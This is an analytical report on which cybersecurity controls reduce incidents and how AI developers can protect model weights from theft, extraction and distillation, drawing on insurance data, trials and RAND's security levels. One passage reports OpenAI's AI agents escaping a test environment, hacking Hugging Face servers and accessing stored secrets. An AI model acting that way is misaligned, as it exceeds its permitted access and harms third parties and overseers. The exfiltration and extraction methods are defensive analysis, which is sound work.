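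This problem has grown since the review. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 policy years, attributes 52% of claims to attacks that began with email. Claims that began with remote access cost the most, $433,000 on average. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports from the same data that ransomware got in through a VPN in 73% of cases in 2025 where investigators identified the route, up from 38% in 2023. These are shares of claims, so they partly reflect how many firms use VPNs. They still show how quickly attackers change their methods, so a ranking built on claims from several years ago may already be out of date.

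### What Marsh's ratios mean

The most detailed figures for single controls come from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the professional services group Marsh McLennan. The report matches clients' answers to a security questionnaire with cyber insurance records from November 2020 to November 2021. The records include paid claims and reports of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each yes-or-no question, the report divides the chance of an incident among firms that answered no by the chance among firms that answered yes, and calls the result signal strength. A value of 2 means that firms without the control had incidents twice as often, and a value below 1 means that firms with the control had them more often.

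The table gives the main results. The third column follows from the second: a ratio of 2 corresponds to 50% fewer events.

| Control | Ratio | Fewer events among firms with it | Share of firms with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that automatically enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 82% | 96% |
| Privileged access management: tight control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 66% | 35% |
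| Endpoint monitoring: advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 55% | 82% |
| A security team that monitors logs and alerts | 2.19 | 54% | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 54% | 24% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 43% | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 36% | 53% |
| MFA for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | 31% | – |

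The ratio for hardening depends on very few firms. In 2025, Coalition's customers made claims at a rate of 1.54% a year, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). If Marsh's clients had events at that rate, a ratio of 5.58 would mean about 7.3% a year for firms without hardening and 1.3% for the rest. Among 1,000 clients, only 40 would lack hardening, and they would have about three events a year. With two events the ratio would be about 3.8, and with four it would be about 7.7. Marsh's true rate was probably higher, because it also counted incidents without a loss, but the ratio can still be unstable when 96% of firms give the same answer.

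The ratio also doesn't measure how much a control could reduce events across many firms. If the controls caused the whole difference, persuading the last 4% of firms to adopt hardening would cut total events by about 15%. Persuading the other 76% to patch high-severity flaws within a week would cut them by about 47%, although the ratio for patching is less than half as large. A national checklist should therefore put more emphasis on fast patching. An AI developer that already enforces its settings automatically would get no further reduction from hardening, despite its ratio of 5.58.

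The controls almost certainly did not cause the whole difference. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, without adjusting for a firm's size, industry or other controls, and the 4% of firms without automated settings probably neglect other security measures too. Marsh McLennan also warns that the ratios cannot be multiplied, because firms tend to adopt controls in bundles. Multiplying the five largest would imply that a firm with all five controls has 174 times fewer events, which is implausible.

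One result in the review shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Two security companies, Arete and Cyentia, found that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of victims without it. MFA can stop an attacker from logging in, but it has no obvious effect on whether a company can restore its files afterwards. The reviewers attribute the gap to firms with MFA being better organised in general, which makes recovery easier. If they are right, better organisation can also produce part of the gap in outcomes that a control does affect.

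In Marsh's results, patching critical flaws quickly had a smaller ratio than patching high-severity flaws quickly, which is odd because critical flaws are more dangerous. Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* suggests that attackers exploit critical flaws so fast that even a week is too slow. The difference could also be another effect of which firms adopt which controls. Only 24% of firms aimed to patch high-severity flaws within a week, against 53% for critical ones, so the smaller group may contain a higher share of unusually careful firms. BitSight's scans are better evidence because they checked whether servers were actually up to date, while Marsh's questionnaire asked about targets.

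### Why MFA protects accounts better than organisations

A Microsoft study in the review found that MFA reduced a user account's risk of compromise by 99%. Google researchers found that a prompt on the user's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. In Marsh's data, however, MFA had the smallest effect of the 11 controls tested, about 31% fewer events. Microsoft and Google were studying a feature of their own products, which may have biased their results, but only an enormous bias could explain a gap this large.

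Much of the gap disappears once we count accounts properly. Suppose that a company has 1,000 accounts, that each has a 5% chance per year of its password falling into an attacker's hands, and that MFA stops 99% of attempts to use such a password. Without MFA, the company is virtually certain to lose at least one account during the year. With MFA on every account, the chance is 39%. With MFA on 980 accounts, and 20 forgotten ones without it, the chance rises to 78%. The same 99% protection per account therefore reduces the company's risk by 61% if coverage is complete, and by only 22% if coverage is 98%. (These numbers assume that passwords leak independently, and that one lost account counts as an incident.)

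MFA also has no effect on attacks that do not involve a login. If, hypothetically, 30% of claims started with a stolen password, even perfect MFA could prevent only 30% of claims. That would be a ratio of 1.43, almost exactly Marsh's figure. A weak result for organisations and a strong result for accounts can therefore both be right.

Marsh McLennan attributes the result to partial use of MFA. Its questionnaire asked separately about MFA for remote logins, for administrators and for the most sensitive data, and the ratios were 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84 respectively. Marsh McLennan treats the 0.85 as no discernible effect, although taken literally it means that firms requiring MFA for administrators had more events than those that did not. It finds a benefit only for firms that answered yes to all three questions. The explanation makes sense technically, but the data do not test it very well, because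 firms that answer yes to all three are also likely to be better run, which would raise the combined ratio even if each use of MFA did little.

The reviewers also suggest that Marsh's clients may be large organisations whose attackers have the resources to get around MFA, for example by taking over a victim's phone number to receive the login codes. Google's lower figure for targeted attacks is consistent with this and is more relevant to an AI developer. If MFA stops 76% of targeted attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 75% chance of getting through at least once.

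Weak versions of MFA may explain some of the failures. NetDiligence's Ransomware Advisory Board, which includes forensics companies and law enforcement, warned in early 2026 that attackers routinely get past MFA where text-message codes or older login methods remain available. A company can answer "yes" to a question about MFA while leaving these methods switched on. Finding the last few accounts and old login pages without strong MFA probably does more to protect a developer's model weights than the initial announcement that MFA is compulsory.

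### Coverage and quality in newer insurance data

By 2025, asking only whether a firm had a control had become less informative. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that between 90% and almost 100% of the organisations in Marsh's latest data used MFA. The share with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of intrusion and helps stop it, had risen from 82% to 91% in two years. When almost every firm has a control, the few without it are an unusual comparison group, so Marsh's analysts looked at how well firms used the controls they had.

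According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each additional 25% of a firm's workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with about a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If the effect compounds, a firm that expanded EDR from half its computers to all of them would be about 19% less likely to have a breach. MFA that resists phishing, such as a physical key that works only with the genuine website, was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other MFA. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

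These effects are far smaller than the 2023 ratios, as one would expect from comparing firms that all have the control to some degree. The figure for rehearsals is somewhat suspect because rehearsals don't keep attackers out. They may expose gaps that the firm then closes, or help staff contain an intrusion before it becomes a claim. But the figure may instead reflect other differences between firms that have time for rehearsals and firms that don't. EDR works more directly, although NetDiligence's board also reports that attackers increasingly switch it off early in an attack.

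In Marsh's 2025 ranking, hardening is first, followed by EDR, logging and monitoring, training with phishing tests, and incident response planning. Fast patching, which tied for fourth in 2023, is not in the top five. This may be because 89% of firms now set a target for patching critical flaws, up from 53%, so having a target no longer separates careful firms from careless ones. The review's second-place ranking for patching, by contrast, is based largely on scans of actual servers.

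Insurers have the data and a financial motive to price policies by each customer's risk. But in a March 2026 summary for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, Pain and Romanosky write that insurers still struggle to distinguish precisely between customers' levels of cyber risk. This is another reason to doubt how much can be learned from questionnaire answers, as it suggests that the controls on insurers' forms explain only a modest part of who suffers an incident.

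### A randomised trial of phishing training

Security training is on most checklists, and it is one of the few items that researchers have tested by random assignment, which removes the selection effect. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email saw a training page, which varied in how interactive it was and whether it discussed that email. In the fifth group, the link led to an ordinary "page not found" error.

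Training helped only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, or about 12.0% against 13.8% when calculated from the rates for each email. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

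An attacker usually needs only one person to click. If a criminal sends an average phishing email to 20 employees, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it. An AI developer should therefore assume that some of its staff will click, and make sure that one stolen login does not give access to the weights.

Ho and colleagues also examined why the training did so little. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than 24%. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they were not randomly assigned to finish it and may have been more careful anyway. The compulsory annual course was not randomly assigned either, so the researchers compared staff who had taken it recently with those who had taken it months before. They found no significant difference in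 clicks, which is weaker evidence than the trial but also suggests that training does little. An earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation found no benefit from training people after they clicked, and some evidence of harm.

The trial seems to conflict with Marsh's figures, in which firms that ran yearly phishing tests had 43% fewer events. The simplest explanation is that those firms were better run in other ways. However, the untrained employees in the trial also received fake phishing emails, so the trial measured the value of the training page and could not detect any benefit from the tests themselves, which might keep people alert. The trial also counted clicks rather than breaches, and a company could gain if trained staff reported suspicious emails sooner. Even so, these unmeasured benefits would have to be large to explain the gap between 1.7 percentage points and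 anything like 43%.

### Patching in 2026

The case for fast patching rests mostly on data from before 2024, and there is now much more to patch. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) dates the increase to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model and AI systems began to find flaws faster than companies could fix them. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German IT website, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 publicly listed vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

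Attackers have so far used about 1.4% (1,363) of the 2026 vulnerabilities. That share has stayed stable while the total has doubled, so the number of flaws under attack has roughly doubled too. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a similar finding from Google, that exploitation grew by almost 100%. The 1.4% is therefore reassuring only if the flaws a firm leaves unpatched are a random selection. A firm whose software contains 1,000 of this year's vulnerabilities should expect attackers to use about 14 of them, and it cannot be sure in advance which.

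Sources disagree on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. KIberblick gives VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation as 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The security company Rapid7 puts 71% of exploitation within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. That implies a median of under a week, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of flaws. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to fix severe flaws, which is soon enough for most flaws if the median is 80 days, but too late for most of the flaws that attackers use if Rapid7's figure is right.

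Some attacks come sooner than 14 days. In November 2026, VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system, on the internet. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were exploiting five newly listed flaws within 24 hours, and that VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. None of the flaws appeared in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. That catalogue is the usual tool for deciding what to patch first, so a firm that relied on it alone would have left these flaws for later.

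Patching faster can cause outages and require more staff. Hendrix and Faler list outages in a single week of November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which suggest that the rush to patch is breaking things. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. An AI developer faces the same trade-off on its training cluster, where a bad update can stop a run on thousands of processors. It can reduce the problem by exposing fewer systems to the internet, since a flaw in a server that outsiders cannot reach is less urgent to patch.

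### Whether to require particular controls

The 2024 reviewers conclude that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk, mainly because how a firm runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. For example, patching speed depends on how responsive administrators are, and MFA loses much of its value when a company rolls it out unevenly. They found no evidence for a "silver bullet" product. They also think patching deadlines waste effort, because attackers never use most flaws and the usual severity scores poorly predict which ones they will use. They would prefer governments to help firms make better decisions, for example by funding public lists of vulnerabilities such as CISA's.

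This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The studies mostly compare firms that chose their own controls, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a government imposes one. Elsewhere the reviewers say only that there is a lack of evidence to support such rules, which is easier to defend. A rule can also specify how well a firm must run a control, as Cyber Essentials already does for cloud logins and update deadlines.

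Compulsory rules can also take account of risk. According to KIberblick's summary, a directive that CISA issued in June 2026 sets US federal agencies' patching deadlines by four questions: whether outsiders can reach the system from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited ones, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The directive avoids much of the waste the reviewers object to, although the OpenEMR case shows that the second question is only as reliable as the catalogue.

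The reviewers accept that few of their studies could show cause and effect and that none was a randomised trial, but they argue that correlation, combined with a technical understanding of how attacks work, is a reliable enough guide. This is persuasive for patching and hardening, because an attacker cannot use a flaw that no longer exists or a service that is switched off. The argument supports the claim that these controls reduce incidents, but not a specific figure such as 82%. It also supports requiring patching as much as recommending it, which makes the reviewers' opposition to such rules harder to understand.

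Phishing training correlated well with fewer incidents and had a sensible mechanism, yet randomised trials found little or no benefit. This is probably because training works only if busy employees read and remember it, whereas a patch works whatever they do next. By this standard, hardening and patching have the strongest case for a place on a checklist, and MFA has nearly as strong a case if it covers every account. Training and response rehearsals depend much more on how people carry them out, so a certificate that records only that a firm has them is weak evidence of protection.

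## How model weights are stolen and which steps a baseline blocks

An attacker who breaks in to steal model weights has to enter the developer's network, gain wider access, reach a copy of the weights and move that copy out. The usual baseline controls, such as patching and multi-factor authentication, act mostly on the first two steps. They do little to protect the copy and almost nothing to stop an attacker from moving it out.

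RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, breaks these steps down into 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way for an attacker to gain access or get closer to the weights. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organisations. The table groups the vectors into RAND's nine categories and gives a rough count of those that the five Cyber Essentials controls would at least hinder.

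| Category | Vectors | Example | Hindered by Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw the victim has not patched | 1 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind logins | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy | 2 |
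| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Using flaws in machine-learning software | 1 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions | 0 |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick for staff to plug in | 1 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaking in through a supplier | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 0 |

By this generous count, the controls affect ten of the 38 vectors. The count understates their value, because phishing happens every day and armed break-ins at data centres are very rare. However, RAND warns that extra protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. It also identifies eight vectors that are probably feasible only for the most capable attackers, mainly states. A leading AI developer can't ignore those eight, although most companies can.

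### Getting in

Attackers often get in through a flaw that the vendor has fixed but the victim has not patched. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software that had been fixable for more than two years. Cyber Essentials requires serious fixes to be installed within 14 days, which in principle would have prevented this, but the software was on an employee's personal computer, which a company's patching tools may not reach.

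Patching does not help against a zero-day, a flaw the vendor does not know about. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Google has recorded attackers using an average of about 30 zero-days a year since 2014, not counting any that went undetected. At best, a baseline reduces the number of running services that attackers could target with a zero-day.

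Attackers can also log in as someone else. MFA stops a thief who has only a password, but attackers can get past its weaker forms cheaply. RAND cites a phishing service that gets past MFA for $400 a month. In 2022, an attacker sent targeted messages to get past an authentication app at Uber, then used the stolen login to reach the company's security software and run code on more machines. Hardware security keys resist this kind of phishing much better.

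CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA finds that the agents use the same techniques against the same flaws as human attackers, but faster and against more organisations. It therefore recommends familiar controls: exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching promptly, adopting phishing-resistant MFA and giving every account the fewest permissions it needs. These controls are still worth having, but attackers are now likely to find any gap in them sooner.

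### Gaining wider access

Attackers usually break into an unimportant machine first. In an attack on the Sands hotel company, the hackers started with a poorly protected test server. They then used mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory, to get a senior engineer's login, and used it to compromise the rest of the network. Cyber Essentials addresses this by requiring separate administrator accounts and the removal of unneeded permissions. But if an administrator logs in to a badly secured machine even once, an attacker there may still be able to capture that login.

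Software also logs in to other software, using stored secrets such as access keys. These usually work for whoever holds them, with no second proof of identity, so MFA does not protect them. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, contain an unprotected secret. At that rate, a research group making 2,000 changes a month would expose about 11 secrets.

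An incident at OpenAI shows how useful stored secrets can be. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Because the agents started inside OpenAI's test environment, controls on entry from the internet were largely irrelevant.

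An attacker moving through a network takes time and leaves traces, which gives defenders a chance to respond. But none of the five Cyber Essentials controls requires anyone to watch for those traces. CISA's red teams attack organisations, with permission, to test their defences. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes a 2026 exercise that fully compromised two organisations. One security team isolated machines within minutes, while the other never detected the breach. A model developer like the second organisation might never know that its weights had been stolen.

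### Reaching a copy of the weights

A developer has checkpoints and backups as well as the model in use, and an attacker needs to steal only the least protected copy. Uber lost user data because it kept backups in a less secure environment outside its main production systems. RAND lists undeleted training checkpoints and "temporary" copies made by researchers as the equivalent risks for weights.

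A baseline can fail even when a company has every control in place on the systems it remembers. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and backups of employees' computers, because an access token covered more files than intended. The leak was large enough to hold dozens of leading models, which each take up a terabyte or more. Cyber Essentials requires secure settings, but it does not require a company to list its copies of a valuable file or look for forgotten ones.

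Encryption protects weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. An attacker who controls that server may get the weights without the key. The machine-learning software on such servers is often insecure. RAND describes how attackers compromised models and reached sensitive data through several flaws in Ray, a system that many leading AI companies use to spread work across computers. Patching helps when a fix exists, but popular machine-learning tools depend on so many other packages that RAND doubts they can be reliably secure.

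### Moving the weights out

Copying the weights out is called exfiltration, and the time it takes is the file size divided by the connection speed. At 10 megabytes per second, copying one terabyte takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, so an attacker who starts on Friday evening would finish well before Monday morning.

The Cyber Essentials firewall rule does not prevent this, because it blocks unauthorised incoming connections but allows most outgoing ones. An ordinary business has little reason to restrict outgoing traffic. Its customer database might be small enough to fit on a phone, so slowing the connection would not help much.

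Suppose, hypothetically, that an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of the first three steps and a 90% chance of getting the weights out. The whole theft then succeeds about 11% of the time. If a baseline cuts the chance of entry to 25% and of wider access to 40%, and changes nothing else, a single attempt succeeds 4.5% of the time, a reduction of 60%. But over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.7% to 90%, a reduction of about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, since a good security team learns from failed ones, but the baseline still helps least against the most persistent attacker.

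### SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary checklists

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by resources and skill. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protection against increasingly capable groups, and suggests measures for each. RAND intends these as a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
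|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Limited access, an access log, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storage on servers only, hardware keys for access, searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output |
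| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage |

Most of SL1 resembles the Cyber Essentials questionnaire. The developer must install updates on company devices within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. It must use MFA for sensitive accounts, give staff only the permissions they need, and run a firewall and antivirus software. It also needs backups, screen locks, basic training and a record of who has accessed the weights. RAND considers all of this sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

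SL2 applies the same basics more thoroughly, and RAND's main concern at this level is to leave no "blind spots". Staff devices must receive security updates within seven days and production systems within 21, which is a week longer than Cyber Essentials allows for serious flaws. An accredited outside company must test the defences, and qualified staff must be available around the clock to respond to a breach.

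The most important differences are in how SL2 treats the weights. Developers must keep them off laptops, record every sensitive interaction, and either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. Staff need a hardware security key to work with the weights. A developer could hold a Cyber Essentials certificate and meet none of these requirements, so the certificate alone is not evidence of SL2 security. Closing the gap is not technically difficult, though, because any large company can buy the products these measures use.

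A developer that met every SL2 requirement would still be exposed to insiders who misuse their authorised access. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but calls them one of the level's biggest risks. SL2 allows the whole relevant development team to have access to the weights, so an outsider who takes over one member's account gets the same access, even if all the staff are loyal.

### What SL3 and SL4 add

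At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies of the weights, which are stored in a few centrally managed places on machines that do not also run less secure software. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to make one. These restrictions shrink the attack surface much more than any general control.

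Authorised staff must also work through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds:

- Staff use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as sending text to the model and receiving text back.
- Staff run any code they like in a secure environment, but can take only a small amount of output away.
- Staff work freely in a room with no network connection, and guards ensure that no electronic storage enters or leaves.

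Reviewing the functions is difficult because even a function that returns one chosen weight lets an engineer extract all the weights by calling it repeatedly. Engineers can also extract weights from a function that lets them define their own measure of the model's error and read the result. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings reads the weights directly, so it satisfies none of the three options. A developer that adopted SL3 in full would therefore have to rebuild some of its research tools.

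SL4 is meant to withstand standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, so RAND no longer relies on software alone. The developer stores the weights on physically separate equipment and connects it to the outside through simple, specialised hardware. Where available, the developer also uses confidential computing, in which the processor runs approved code in a protected area and keeps the weights encrypted outside it. RAND also requires four independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3, because it assumes such attackers hold several zero-days at once.

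Compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard baselines for cloud services, is one of dozens of SL4 measures. Another is running software inside the protected area that continually tries to send data out, to check that it can't. This seems worthwhile, since one expert told RAND that such tests find about 300 unintended connections a year on classified networks that are supposed to be isolated.

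Experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but much less on those for the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. SL3 and SL4 address the right steps, but nobody has shown how much they reduce the risk. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

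### How much time an output limit buys

Among the SL4 measures, a hardware limit on output has the clearest logic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. Other controls try to keep attackers out, but this one works even if all the others have failed and nobody has noticed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes such a cap for the same reason.

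The table shows how long a theft takes at different limits. The first column of times is for a full one-terabyte copy. The second is for a copy with four bits per weight instead of 16, which RAND notes still performs decently. The third is for a quarter of that reduced copy. RAND thinks this could be enough to obtain dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of separate "expert" parts.

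| Output limit | Full copy (1 TB) | Reduced copy (250 GB) | Partial copy (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 29 days | 7 days |
| 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 400 kB per hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |

RAND gives the 5% figure as an example for all traffic leaving an SL4 storage site, and 400 kB per hour as an example for one SL3 server. Because thieves can compress the weights, RAND advises developers to set limits as if the model were a tenth of its real size or less. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also examines compression and still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

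Whether 116 days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer notices the theft. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent attackers stay hidden for years, so a limit of 100 kB per second without good monitoring might only delay the theft. A limit of 5% a year is much safer because even the partial copy takes more than a year, and by then the model may be out of date.

RAND's example quotas for researchers are less strict than they look. RAND suggests a limit of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One account would need 83 years to copy a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could take the full copy in 20 months and the partial copy in about five weeks. In a year, the accounts could take out 60% of the weights, although RAND recommends a total below 1% for this kind of access. A developer should therefore cap the total as well as each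 account.

The limit also applies to paying customers. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% of its size a year is about 1.6 kB per second. If a token takes up about four bytes, that allows some 34 million tokens a day, far too few for a popular service. A limit of 100 kB per second would allow about 2.2 billion. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others saying they would severely harm legitimate use.

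Text compresses much more than weights do, so a developer can compress the model's answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. If a developer runs the model at several sites, each with its own limit of 5% of the weights per year, an attacker who controls 20 sites could take a different twentieth from each and have the whole model in a year. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes also requiring every message that leaves a server to answer an incoming request. It reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data, so such limits are practical for at least one leading developer.

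### Second copies and the two known leaks

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that an output limit must cover every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights. An attacker can get around it by stealing a copy that it doesn't cover, such as a backup at another site or a copy at a cloud partner, or by carrying a hard drive out of the building. Developers also sometimes need fast connections, for example to install a model in a new data centre, and an attacker may wait until one is open.

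Both leaks that RAND counts involved copies the developer had shared. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved outside researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.

A baseline checklist would probably not have prevented either leak. The recipients had permission to hold the files, so nobody needed to steal a password or exploit an unpatched server. Requiring recipients to hold a security certificate would not have helped much, because a certified organisation can still employ someone who shares a file. Letting outsiders use the model through an interface, without giving them the weights, would have prevented both leaks but sacrificed the research that Meta wanted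 to encourage.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed a later theft of a leading model's weights. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of operations they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

### Extracting weights through the public interface

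An attacker can also try to work out the weights from a model's answers. This is called model extraction, and it requires no intrusion. RAND and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, both cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface.

The method relies on the last step of text generation, in which the model multiplies an internal list of numbers, perhaps 4,000 long, by a large table to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The scores therefore vary in only 4,000 independent ways, however many questions the attacker asks. An attacker who collects the scores from a little over 4,000 different questions can work out the length of the list and recover the table, apart from a change of coordinates. In this example the table has 400 million entries, which is only 0.04%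 of a model with a trillion weights.

Experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract the rest of the weights, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND suggests limiting how fast each login can use the model, and estimates that extracting all the weights would probably take months even at 100 tokens per second. It would likely take far longer if the attacker receives only text. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, so extracting a terabyte at that speed would take around 150 years, even if every token revealed something new about the weights. Under the same unrealistic assumption, an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need about eight weeks. Extraction seems to be a smaller threat than copying the weight file, as long as the interface does not return detailed scores.

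### Distillation

In distillation, an attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers instead of stealing the weights. Developers commonly use the technique on their own models, and it becomes a kind of theft only when someone does it to a competitor's model without permission. In April 2026, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year. The Chinese embassy called the White House claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

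The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave much more detail in September. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, over millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. It adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

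According to the agencies, the companies sent requests to the models through cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is, and through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which get around bans on users in certain countries. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched automatically to another. They checked the quality of the answers to detect whether the provider was tampering with them.

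Some of the details are less convincing. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and link it to the company's R1 and V3 models. Their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared in August and September 2025, months after R1's release, and so could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot AI includes a GPT model whose weights OpenAI gives away free. These problems do not refute the main accusation. It matches what the US developers had said, though they have a commercial interest in it.

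No conventional baseline addresses distillation, because the attacker is a customer. An output limit doesn't help either, since it is meant to let customers' traffic through. A billion tokens come to about 4 GB, which would pass through a limit of 100 kB per second in 11 hours. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $25,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

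RAND first includes measures against distillation at SL3, where the developer blocks suspicious query patterns and limits the speed of each login. A speed limit works only if the attacker has few accounts. At 100 tokens per second, one account needs 116 days to collect a billion tokens, but 100 accounts need only 28 hours. The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud providers and resellers share information, since each may see only a small part of a campaign. They also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. Google Cloud advises companies that sell access to models to monitor that access for signs of distillation.

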